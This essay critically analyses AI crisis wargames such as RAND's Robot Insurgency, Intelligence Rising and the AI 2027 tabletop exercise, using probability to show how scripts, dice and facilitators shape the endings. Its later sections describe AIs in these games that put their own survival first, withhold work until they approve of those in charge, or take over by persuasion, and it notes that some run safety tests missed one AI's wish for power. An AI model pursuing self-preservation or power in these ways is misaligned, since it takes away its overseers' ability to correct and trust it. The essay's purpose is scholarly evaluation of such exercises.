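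P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence. Evidence changes that probability only if the chance of seeing the evidence depends on whether the claim is true.

Suppose a player starts with a 5% prior that uncontrolled AI agents could really mount an attack like this within the next few years. (This number is illustrative, as are all the probabilities and costs in the examples below.) The evidence is that the attack appears in the game. It appears because RAND wrote it, so it has a probability of 1 if the danger is real and also a probability of 1 if it isn't:

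0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

The player should still believe 5%. Playing the scenario ten more times wouldn't change the answer, and neither would a more frightening briefing.

RAND's decision to write the scenario is some evidence that the danger is real, because a serious research organisation is more likely to study a real danger. If RAND were 1.2 times as likely to write it when the danger was real, the 5% would rise to about 6%. But the player could have made that small revision on reading the invitation. Smith and colleagues also say that they picked the risk partly because people regularly discuss it, which many of the players will have known. The expert's briefing might include real facts about AI that are new to a player, but those would be equally good evidence in a memo.

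A game can tell players more about whether the government is prepared. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that it is unprepared. Suppose also that a team representing an unprepared government would fail in the exercise with a probability of 0.9, and a team representing a prepared one with a probability of 0.3. If the team fails, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

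The player should now be 75% confident that the government is unprepared. If the team had succeeded, the figure would have dropped to 12.5%. The exercise is informative because the team could have either succeeded or failed, and because preparation would have made success more likely.

A harsher script makes failure weaker evidence that a government is unprepared. If the crisis is so bad that a prepared government fails with a probability of 0.9 and an unprepared one with a probability of 0.98, a failure raises a 50% probability that the government is unprepared to only about 52%. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players said that an effective response might be impossible, but the cause could be poor American preparedness or the number of infected systems in RAND's script. The first turn is better evidence, because players wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug and lacked a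 good list, which a well-prepared government would have had. But only some of the players were officials, and the others may not have known what plans already exist.

Repeating the game helps less than it might seem, because any flaw in the script affects every run. On the first set of numbers, four independent failures would raise a player's confidence from 50% to almost 99%. Four failures under the same script are not independent, so they should raise it less.

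A player can still have good reason to leave more worried than they arrived. Suppose they start out thinking that the attack has a 5% chance of happening and that the government has a 50% chance of being unprepared. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 2.5%. If the failed exercise then raises their estimate of unpreparedness to 75%, the chance of both rises to 3.75%. The increase comes entirely from their view of the government, because they have learned nothing new about AI. A critic would therefore also be wrong to treat any increase in worry as proof of fearmongering.

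RAND also had a forecasting program, which was better suited than a game to estimating the likelihood of an attack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) reports 327 forecasts by 67 forecasters on whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. The question was about states, not runaway agents, but unlike a scenario, it had a date set in advance when everyone could see which forecasters had been wrong.

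Real incidents, such as those in CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*, are also evidence. They should raise a 5% prior at least a little, since they are more likely in a world where agents are hard to control.

The same reasoning applies to Intelligence Rising, which Axios thought had validated the alarm about an AI race. If companies in the game would nearly always race, even in a world where real companies were cautious, then the 43 games are little evidence that real companies will race.

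### A fast clock

The pace of AI progress is a less noticeable premise than a cyberattack. In Intelligence Rising, players invest in research to move up a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. Radically transformative AI is at the top, and the designers compare its effect on society to that of farming and the steam engine. Players can speed up or slow down, but the designers decided roughly how many two-year rounds it would take to reach the top.

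Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI advance faster in the scenario than their own median estimates, partly to change players' expectations and partly so that the most advanced AI would arrive while the world's governments and rivalries were still familiar. Players representing China in 2060 would have to invent most of the details about the country.

That date was plausible at the time. The designers built the first structured version of the game in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from that year in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A player with similar views would have found the game startlingly fast.

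The scenario's faster pace proved more accurate than the designers' actual estimates. The designers note that experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated how well AI would do on tests in 2024 and 2025. Players who came away expecting faster progress were therefore mostly changing their views in the right direction.

The game itself didn't give players a good reason to change their views on how fast AI will progress. Players who saw AI transform the world in an afternoon were seeing the speed the designers had chosen, which would have been the same if real progress had stalled in 2021.

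A better defence of the fast clock doesn't depend on hindsight. A median is the point at which a forecaster thinks faster and slower progress are equally likely, so the designers must have given some weight to faster progress. If they thought there was a 20% chance of progress as fast as in the game, it was sensible to have players practise for it, just as engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry. Players could then fairly conclude that progress *might* be faster than they expected, but not that it would be.

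Facilitators could make that distinction in one sentence at the start, by telling players that events in the game move faster than the designers expect them to in reality, and why. The political setting would stay just as familiar. The game might become a little less persuasive, but only to the extent that players had mistaken its pace for a forecast.

### Every drill assumes the fire

In the fire-drill comparison, RAND's rogue agents are the alarm bell, and nobody has to show that such agents are likely before the exercise begins.

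People who want governments to plan for AI emergencies often argue that planning is worthwhile even when the threat is uncertain. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) names loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead as contingencies the American government should have plans for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and building a stronger safety culture,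 both of which would be useful even if no AI ever escaped.

The fire drill comparison answers the complaint that the premise is unproven, because a drill can reveal blocked exits however likely a fire is. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* presents election exercises as a model. Those exercises also took their premise, an authoritarian's victory, as given. The players tested whether democratic institutions would hold, while polls gave separate evidence of the candidate's chances.

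But the comparison with fire also hides two difficulties. The first is cost. A fire drill takes ten minutes and mainly teaches people to use the stairs, but when an exercise leads to expensive recommendations, the probability of the crisis matters. Suppose a response plan costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage in an attack. The plan is worth having if the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. If installing off switches in every connected vehicle and robot costs $50 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage, it is worth doing only if the chance is above 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% should write the plan and skip the switches. A game can help estimate the damage prevented, because players find out what they would lack in a crisis, but it can't establish how likely an attack is.

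The second difficulty is that people prepare for the particular emergency they have rehearsed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of governments that planned too much for one kind of emergency. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners had not anticipated a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national scenarios for emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

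Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collect one scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then count the scenarios in which a given government capability would help, because a capability that helps in most of them is a good investment whichever one comes true.

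In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they put little trust in the ranking. Their method also doesn't remove the writers' influence. When more than one scenario fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one, so a critic could still say the collection leans towards disaster.

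By this standard, the range of scenarios in RAND's series is easier to defend than Robot Insurgency alone. But the variety helps RAND's analysts more than it helps most players, because an official who has time for one session will rehearse only one crisis.

### How a new premise changes the lesson

RAND's games also make a useful comparison, because the two-turn format stays about the same while the premise changes.

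| Exercise | What the players are told | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | AI agents that nobody controls have attacked the United States | Quick attribution, resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company says it has got there | Ways to check such claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
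| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus has escaped and caused a pandemic | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | Criminals are using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing of AI |

Players' recommendations closely follow the scenario's premises. Predd and colleagues report that players in Two Moonshots often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American AI companies. The players Shenk and colleagues observed ranked detecting disease outbreaks first. In the European games of Shamir and colleagues, the second turn introduced a rival model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials lost the leverage they had held over a single developer, and then discussed how hard such models are to monitor.

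None of this is sinister, since players in a pandemic scenario have little reason to ask for power stations. But a reader who treats any one of these reports as a general list of what governments need will mostly get the priorities of whoever chose the scenario.

The starting scenario doesn't determine every answer. In Two Moonshots, RAND gave all the players the same scenario, and they disagreed about the most important policy question in it. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

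The AI 2027 exercise shows how much a new scenario can change. *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, a LessWrong post by someone who played a rogue AI in the original version, describes a group exploring what would happen if AI developed as fast as in *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, ran the original once to learn how it worked. It then wrote a new scenario about farm animals, tried it out at a conference, and played a revised version in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement.

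The Warsaw game took three hours and had four rounds. Its scenario began in January 2029, with a Vance administration in Washington. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, and animal advocates and their funders. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

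The players learned mostly about campaigning for animals. The American team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round, and alternative proteins stalled there for the rest of the game. Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but these had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and available. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the American government had them fired. The organisers drew conclusions that players of the original exercise would be unlikely to reach: animal groups should build relationships with AI companies, connect their cause to food security, and plan for large donations from newly rich AI employees.

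The game supports some of these lessons better than others. One participant came away more convinced that time to influence the future for animals was running out, and the organisers also noted how quickly opportunities closed. But the strikers lost their leverage when they did because the organisers had AGI arrive after the second round, and that choice is not evidence of when it will actually arrive. Another participant thought that the animal groups were badly unprepared and that perhaps none of them had a proper strategy. The game is much better evidence of poor preparation, since a group with a strategy might have done better on the same schedule.

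Both versions of the animal game ended with the United States and China heading towards war and the animals forgotten. The organisers said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Two runs are too few to tell whether the ending came from the mechanics of the original game, the tensions written into the new story, or what the players already believed about the two countries.

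## How rules, dice and facilitators produce the ending

Intelligence Rising's designers have published many of its rules and the patterns they noticed in 43 games, so its endings are easier to trace to their causes than the animal-welfare game's.

### What players can do in Intelligence Rising

A standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. Each round represents two years. The teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once.

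Each team gets two "policy actions" per round, which can be almost anything the players think of, from a tariff to a naval blockade. It also decides how to use its AI research capacity, which stands for researchers, data and computing power. A team can keep either kind of move secret, and the facilitator then settles the result in private. Teams also have scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. For example, China's players might use cyber power to break into Alphabet's network and copy its research.

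The technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in complex environments. At the top are two kinds of radically transformative AI: AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord, and a broad collection of AI services. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which a team got one die for each unit of talent it put into a project, so a company with more researchers had more chances of a breakthrough.

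New AI products strengthen the teams but also create "concerns", such as disinformation or job losses. Unaddressed concerns reduce global stability, as do hostile acts between the United States and China. Stability starts at 7 out of 10, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Every second turn, a die roll decides the American presidential election, with adjustments for factors such as civil unrest and the economy.

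Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses. Governments can win by accumulating hard, soft or cyber power. A team that builds radically transformative AI must roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

### A rule that came back as a finding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that, unless governments act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns" that states must then handle. In the next sentence, they report that in most games companies move faster than governments can plan for new problems and govern them. Someone who heard only the second statement would think it was a finding from the games.

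The rules allowed governments to avoid this result by regulating early or investing in foresight, so it also depended on the players, who rarely did enough of either. The designers say government players struggled to come up with inventive policies and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared.

But other rules made it hard for governments to keep up. An American president gets four policy actions in a term, because each turn allows two and elections come every two turns. Players sometimes used theirs only to improve their party's chances at the next election. A real administration can write AI rules, negotiate with Beijing and campaign at the same time. The designers reasonably limited actions to reflect how scarce officials' attention is, but the number was their choice. Running some games with four actions per turn would show how much of the governments' failure came from the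 limit.

The designers report that a full state takeover of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, which often gives China an advantage. When American players attempt a takeover, the facilitator makes them pass extra checks, including one for opposition in Congress and a soft-power contest that represents the company's legal challenges. These obstacles are realistic, but they reflect a view of American politics that the designers built into the game before anyone played it.

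The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company tend to sit together and plan their moves jointly, although the facilitator presents them as separate teams and no rule requires them to cooperate. The lack of a rule doesn't make this behaviour evidence of how the real government and companies would act, because it may only reflect what people in Europe and North America, where almost all the in-person games took place, believe about China.

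In the elections, a die decides who wins, the facilitator adjusts the odds, and the players decide how the new president behaves. The designers found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements, though players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that a new government in Washington could greatly affect the race and was already doing so. The games couldn't support that claim, though the news may have, because nobody at the table knew what a future president would do.

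It is also somewhat uncertain how often these patterns occurred, because the facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. They separately listed what they had learned, then sorted the answers together. This was a sensible way to organise their recollections, but for the other 26 games they had only their memories and any reports they had written for clients. "Most games" is an estimate by people who knew what the game was supposed to teach.

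### One unsafe system is enough

More than one team often reaches radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and if any of the systems is unsafe, the story ends badly. If *n* teams each build a system with probability *p* of being safe, the chance of a good ending is *p* to the power *n*.

If *p* is 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and about 34% with three. For three teams to have a 70% chance, each system would need about an 89% chance of being safe.

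This rule partly explains why the designers report that coordination leads to better endings. Joint projects and nationalisation can both reduce the number of rolls. If two teams merge their projects, the chance of a good ending rises from 49% to 70%, even if they do no additional safety research.

The rule reflects the view that one unsafe system can ruin everything, however many safe ones there are. Someone who thinks safe systems could contain an unsafe one would write the opposite rule, under which the ending is good if at least one system is safe. The chance of a good ending is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

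| Teams that build the most advanced AI | Good ending if every system must be safe | Good ending if one safe system is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% |

Players learn from the designers' rule that a crowded race is deadly, but with the same moves under the alternative rule, they would learn that having many competitors is good. Nobody has observed a world with several such systems, so the choice between these rules has to rest on arguments about AI.

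Separate rolls also treat the systems' failures as independent. Real companies copy each other's methods, so a hidden flaw in one company's safety technique may well be present in its competitors' systems too. If the systems always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a good ending would be 70% for any number of teams. If their failures were partly correlated, the chance with two teams would be between 49% and 70%.

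The facilitator can influence both numbers in the formula. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed in how they decided how safe an advanced AI was, which affects *p*. A facilitator could also announce a scientific breakthrough as an independent discovery, allowing several teams to reach the top of the tree at once, which affects *n*. A facilitator who thinks advanced AI is very hard to make safe will probably set worse odds and then see more disasters.

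The designers say that in most of the endings they describe, humanity's survival comes down to a roll of the dice, "something that we should all find unacceptable". This may be a fair comment on real AI companies, but the designers put the dice in the game. A roll is typically needed even when every team has signed a strict treaty and nobody has tried to cheat. Players can improve their odds through diplomacy, but they usually can't avoid the roll.

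### The offer that no team accepted

None of the teams accepted the facilitator's offer to delay their most advanced AI over safety concerns, which is more interesting because no rule made them refuse. Ignorance of AI safety is a poor explanation, since many players came from backgrounds where the subject was familiar.

The victory conditions could explain it. Suppose a team can deploy its AI now, with a 70% chance that it is safe. If the team waits one turn, that chance rises to 90%, but a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first, with a system that has a 70% chance of being safe. For simplicity, suppose only the first system deployed matters.

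A team that cares only about its own victory deploys, because deploying gives it a 70% chance of success and waiting gives it 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A team that cares only about whether humanity survives should also count the rival's safe system as a success. Waiting then gives it a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%, chance, so it doesn't deploy yet. The two teams have the same information about the danger but make opposite choices because they have different goals.

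The designers call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. In one online game, a player on the American team helped negotiate an agreement to stop most research into more powerful AI. When China looked likely to win through cyber power, the player agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking part of the deal. Alphabet then went much further and pursued AGI. The player later regretted not seeing sooner that a rival winning was better than everyone losing, and wished the game let all the teams win together.

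Victory conditions are probably only part of the explanation. Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all games of an earlier version, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even after previous advances had proved risky. The designers had not yet formalised the victory conditions, although players already had roles with goals. These observations came from a few games and concern research more than deployment.

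Timing may also have mattered. The offer to wait came near the end of a session of about four hours, when the players might have been keen to see what happened. They would have had few later turns, if any, in which to benefit from waiting.

It seems unlikely that players were just following the facilitator's suggestions, because they tended to decline an invitation to wait but accept one to cheat. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. Both responses are what one would expect if players were trying to win.

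The finding about broken treaties is consistent with most teams being honest most of the time. If each of four teams independently has an 80% chance of keeping its word, all four will do so in about 41% of games (0.8⁴), and at least one will defect in the other 59%.

Players do sometimes hold back. The designers say that pausing development before anyone reached the top of the tree often prevented a catastrophe, although they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. In the online game in which Alphabet broke the agreement, China gained an overwhelming lead and, with no serious rival to fear, spent years checking its AI before fully deploying it. One game proves little, but this one fits the idea that players are willing to wait when waiting won't stop them from winning.

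Real companies also have rivals, so dismissing the result as an artefact would be a mistake. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the participants' real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Researchers could check those predictions against what had actually happened, but they can't yet do that for the release of a radically transformative AI. An easy experiment would be to give half the groups a shared victory condition based on human survival. If those teams also refused to wait, the victory conditions would be a much less likely explanation.

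### What the facilitator decides

Most decisions in Intelligence Rising are policy actions, and players can attempt almost anything, so no rulebook could list all the consequences. Avin and colleagues say that in the earliest, unstructured games, results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how governments, companies and AI work. The later rules narrowed the facilitator's discretion but still required a lot of judgement on the spot.

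The online game with the broken agreement shows how much can depend on these rulings. After all four teams agreed to stop most research into more powerful AI, the American players thought they had halted progress, but the facilitator explained that companies nobody was playing would carry on. Later, in a private call, the facilitator told China's player that other countries would condone military force against Alphabet. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. The facilitator admitted afterwards that one of Alphabet's moves had come as a surprise, and that dice should have decided whether it worked.

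None of these rulings was absurd. A real treaty would probably have outsiders too, and they might well keep working. But another facilitator might have let the agreement bring in the remaining companies, or might have told China that an attack would turn the world against it, and the exercise could have ended much more peacefully. Players also had no chance to dispute what the facilitator told another team in private.

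It is therefore hard for the designers to avoid pushing stories in particular directions, which they admit to doing "both explicitly and implicitly". Explicit steering, such as a facilitator announcing a breakthrough, is easier to spot than implicit steering, which comes from the facilitator's sense of what is plausible. A facilitator who has spent years worrying about an AI race will find it natural for a rival to respond to good news with sabotage, and may not notice having made a choice.

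The facilitators influenced the study as well as the games. The three who supplied its observations also helped create Intelligence Rising, ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games (some of them together) and co-wrote the paper. They regularly shared lessons with one another. When all three report the same pattern, their reports are therefore not independent. They disclose all this in the paper and ask readers to keep it in mind.

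The designers have tried to limit the problem. After an early game, the facilitator revealed any hidden information, and the players recorded what surprised them and where they disagreed with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues call this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. They also say they stressed the game's sped-up pace of AI progress in every debrief, so players who stayed to the end heard about it. A debrief can correct what players take away from the ending, but only after the facilitator's rulings have produced it.

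Fixed rules make games more consistent, but they give more influence to whoever writes them. In Intelligence Rising, largely the same people wrote the rules and applied them. Having a sceptic of AI doom scenarios adjudicate some games would be more informative than adding more rules. If the endings stayed the same, critics would have less reason to blame the facilitators.

### An AI whose goals come from dice

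In the AI Futures Project's exercise, unlike in Intelligence Rising, one player acts as the AI. Steven Adler, who took that part in one run, describes the rules in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players can't change that forecast just by disagreeing with it, but they choose how their characters respond. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guides the game.

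Dice determine the AI's initial values. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can give the AI goals that match humans' goals, or a mixture of good and bad ones. The humans may not know which kind of AI they have. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the agents are out of control in every run.

This leads to some unexpected games. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, meaning their goals conflicted with what people wanted, yet they refused to build more powerful successors because they feared losing control of them. In another, an American AI stopped helping its company make better AI until people it trusted were in charge. Organisers who only wanted to frighten their guests seem unlikely to have invented either story.

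The AI Futures Project says that every run is different, but cyberattacks always occur and most runs end with superintelligence. Taiwan is invaded in some runs, and a few escalate into a third world war. It isn't surprising that superintelligence is so common, since the game begins with an AI that programs better than any human and then speeds up on schedule. The organisers chose that starting point because it was the last moment in their story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction.

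The proportion of runs with a friendly AI is not evidence of how likely a friendly AI is in reality. If a third of the possible rolls gave the AI good values, about a third of the runs would start with a well-meaning AI, whatever the real odds. The list of possible goals reflects the organisers' opinion of how difficult the problem is, so a player who wants to examine that opinion can ask to see the list.

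Dice also make the ending a poor measure of how well people played. At a conference in 2024, a group reached a good ending in an early version of the exercise. One participant thought a roll that gave the AI almost ideal morals had saved them, because the pause they had agreed on was too weak to stop a hostile AI. Another group could make better decisions and still lose because of a bad roll. Players will learn more by reviewing what they knew at each point than by asking who won.

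Even with dice, the facilitator has a lot to decide. Adler acknowledges that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, so the facilitator has to judge what a much smarter AI could have achieved. This judgment is important when an AI player tries persuasion. If the facilitator thinks a superhuman AI could talk a president into almost anything, the player can take over quite early without using force. A participant in another run wished that the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on rulings a facilitator had to make quickly.

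### Two runs with opposite endings

One participant played two versions of the exercise, with opposite outcomes. In the version resembling the plan in *AI 2040*, the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other version, China was the worried and competent power, the American companies and other players behaved roughly as people expected them to, and the AIs won easily.

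The participant said this was because China had much less leverage. The United States had more of the computing power needed for advanced AI, and more international influence. When a cautious United States offered a deal, China was happy to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. But a cautious China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear an AI takeover. Chinese diplomats couldn't even win the support of economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

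Other factors also worked against the humans. The AI in the second game wanted power but had some ethical limits. In their safety tests, the American companies looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed its desire for power. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

These results are good evidence against the charge that the exercise always leads to doom, because the same organisation's game produced both an easy victory for humans and an easy defeat. But the players may not have determined the outcome. The biggest difference between the runs was the scenario, which specified who would be cautious and competent before anyone made a decision.

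The human victory therefore gives only limited support to the AI Futures Project's plan. It suggests that the plan could work if an American government were willing and able to carry out something like it, and if the facilitator's other assumptions were sound. But the scenario assumed such a government, which is the part sceptics are most likely to doubt, so the run gives no reason to expect one.

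The participant learned something more useful from the defeat, because other people can check the explanation without playing. They can find out how much computing power each country has, ask diplomats whether Brazil would side with China in such a dispute, and look at what companies' safety tests measure. If China has more leverage than the players assumed, the lesson would have to change. An exercise that depends on its assumptions can still be valuable if it reveals one that people can test.

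Two runs aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most, since the AI's goals, the players' skill and which power was cautious could all have affected the result. The organisers could give each version the same AI goals and play it several times with different groups. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early in the game, and wanted to try again to see whether it could win. If China won with the same scenario and the same kind of AI, that would show that players' decisions can change the ending.

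## Who plays, and why living through a scenario changes minds

Organisers choose the players as well as the scenario. Their choice of players affects both what happens in the game and how much weight anyone should give to the players' views at the end.

### How organisers find their players

The groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency differed a lot from run to run, as figures from Smith and colleagues show.

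| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 officials took part in the same run. In run 3, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, in a game about the country's most senior security officials.

RAND first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by other invitees or its own AI experts. Some players had been deputy secretaries. These criteria are sensible for gathering people who might have to manage such a crisis, but the players' views are a poor guide to what officials in general think about AI, because someone who considers AGI a fad is less likely to be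 invited.

Intelligence Rising recruits players by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as clustered around groups interested in AI strategy and AI risks. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work. A further 14 games had at least a couple of players who worked in the field or were training to, bringing the total to 39.

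The five games at effective altruism conferences, where most people already know and care about AI risk, were also large, with 20 to 60 players each, or 100 to 300 in total. If the other 38 games had the usual eight to 12 players, they add roughly 300 to 450 people. So roughly a fifth to a half of all players took part at an effective altruism conference.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think knowledgeable players make the game more realistic, and someone who works at an AI company does know which corners a company might cut. But people who have already chosen a career in AI risk can't show whether the game would persuade anyone else to take the risk seriously. And when the same storyline keeps appearing, it may be because the players already had it in mind before the game began.

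### What "participants concluded" can mean

RAND's report on Robot Insurgency often describes what participants identified, noted or emphasised, but RAND's own analysts reconstructed these views from notes. Smith and colleagues write that "many" players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, but don't say how many, or whether those players were officials or analysts.

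Fifty players also provide less information than 50 people interviewed separately, because people who spend two hours in a room together influence one another. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) measures, from 0 to 1, how much more alike opinions are within a group than between groups. RAND had 50 players in groups averaging 12.5. If ρ were 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, their opinions would provide as much information as those of about 11 independent people. If everyone in a room always came to agree, they would provide as much as those of four.

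Some of RAND's findings hold up well despite this. Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. Run 4 had no analysts, so the doubt there came from people who had worked in government. Officials are also well placed to know what their agencies can switch off, whatever they think about AGI.

A headline such as "officials conclude that rogue AI is a grave threat" would be much harder to defend, because RAND picked many of the players for their interest in AI and then told them that rogue agents had attacked the country. "Participants concluded" would be wrong for Intelligence Rising, since the published lessons are those of the three facilitators. The designers have also run evaluations with players and plan to publish them separately.

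### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

People who play through a scripted attack often raise their estimate of how likely a real one is, even though the script is no evidence that one is coming. Psychologists have known for decades that just imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The Carter group thought Carter was more likely to win than the Ford group did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game.

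Carroll also asked some of the students to explain why the event had happened. Their predictions didn't differ from those of students who had only imagined it, so imagining it was apparently enough. Carroll attributes this to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. But imagining a good season didn't change the students' predictions of how many games the team would win.

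Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that the effect can extend to what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes their experiments. People asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when offered the service. An organiser who wants officials to act on a danger, and not just rate it as more likely, should find the cable television result the most interesting.

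A crisis exercise requires much more imagination than any of these experiments. Players spend hours acting out the event, with a briefing, a role and colleagues who behave as if it were happening. This might make the effect stronger. But an official with 20 years' experience of cyberattacks has more knowledge to draw on than a student guessing about football, so the official's estimates may shift less. The only way to find out how far players' estimates shift is to ask for them before and after a game.

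Sherman and colleagues add that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. A game could therefore backfire, because a player who spends two hours trying and failing to picture software agents taking over a factory may go home reassured. In both cases the player's estimate changes with how well the story is told, which has nothing to do with how great the danger is.

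### A detailed story seems likelier than a vague one

Exercises have to be specific. Players can't respond to "something goes wrong with AI", so the scenario writers add places, dates, causes and consequences. Each addition makes the scenario as a whole less probable, since for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(B)

Two events can't both happen more often than either one happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people regularly judge otherwise, a mistake known as the *conjunction fallacy*. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Russian invasion of Poland *and* the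 same suspension.

The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, so the forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely as an event it contained. In a similar mistake, 245 students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause misleads people. It's easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be *if* Russia invaded Poland than to judge how likely both events are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. A crisis exercise encourages the same error, because players spend the whole session working out what would follow if the premise were true.

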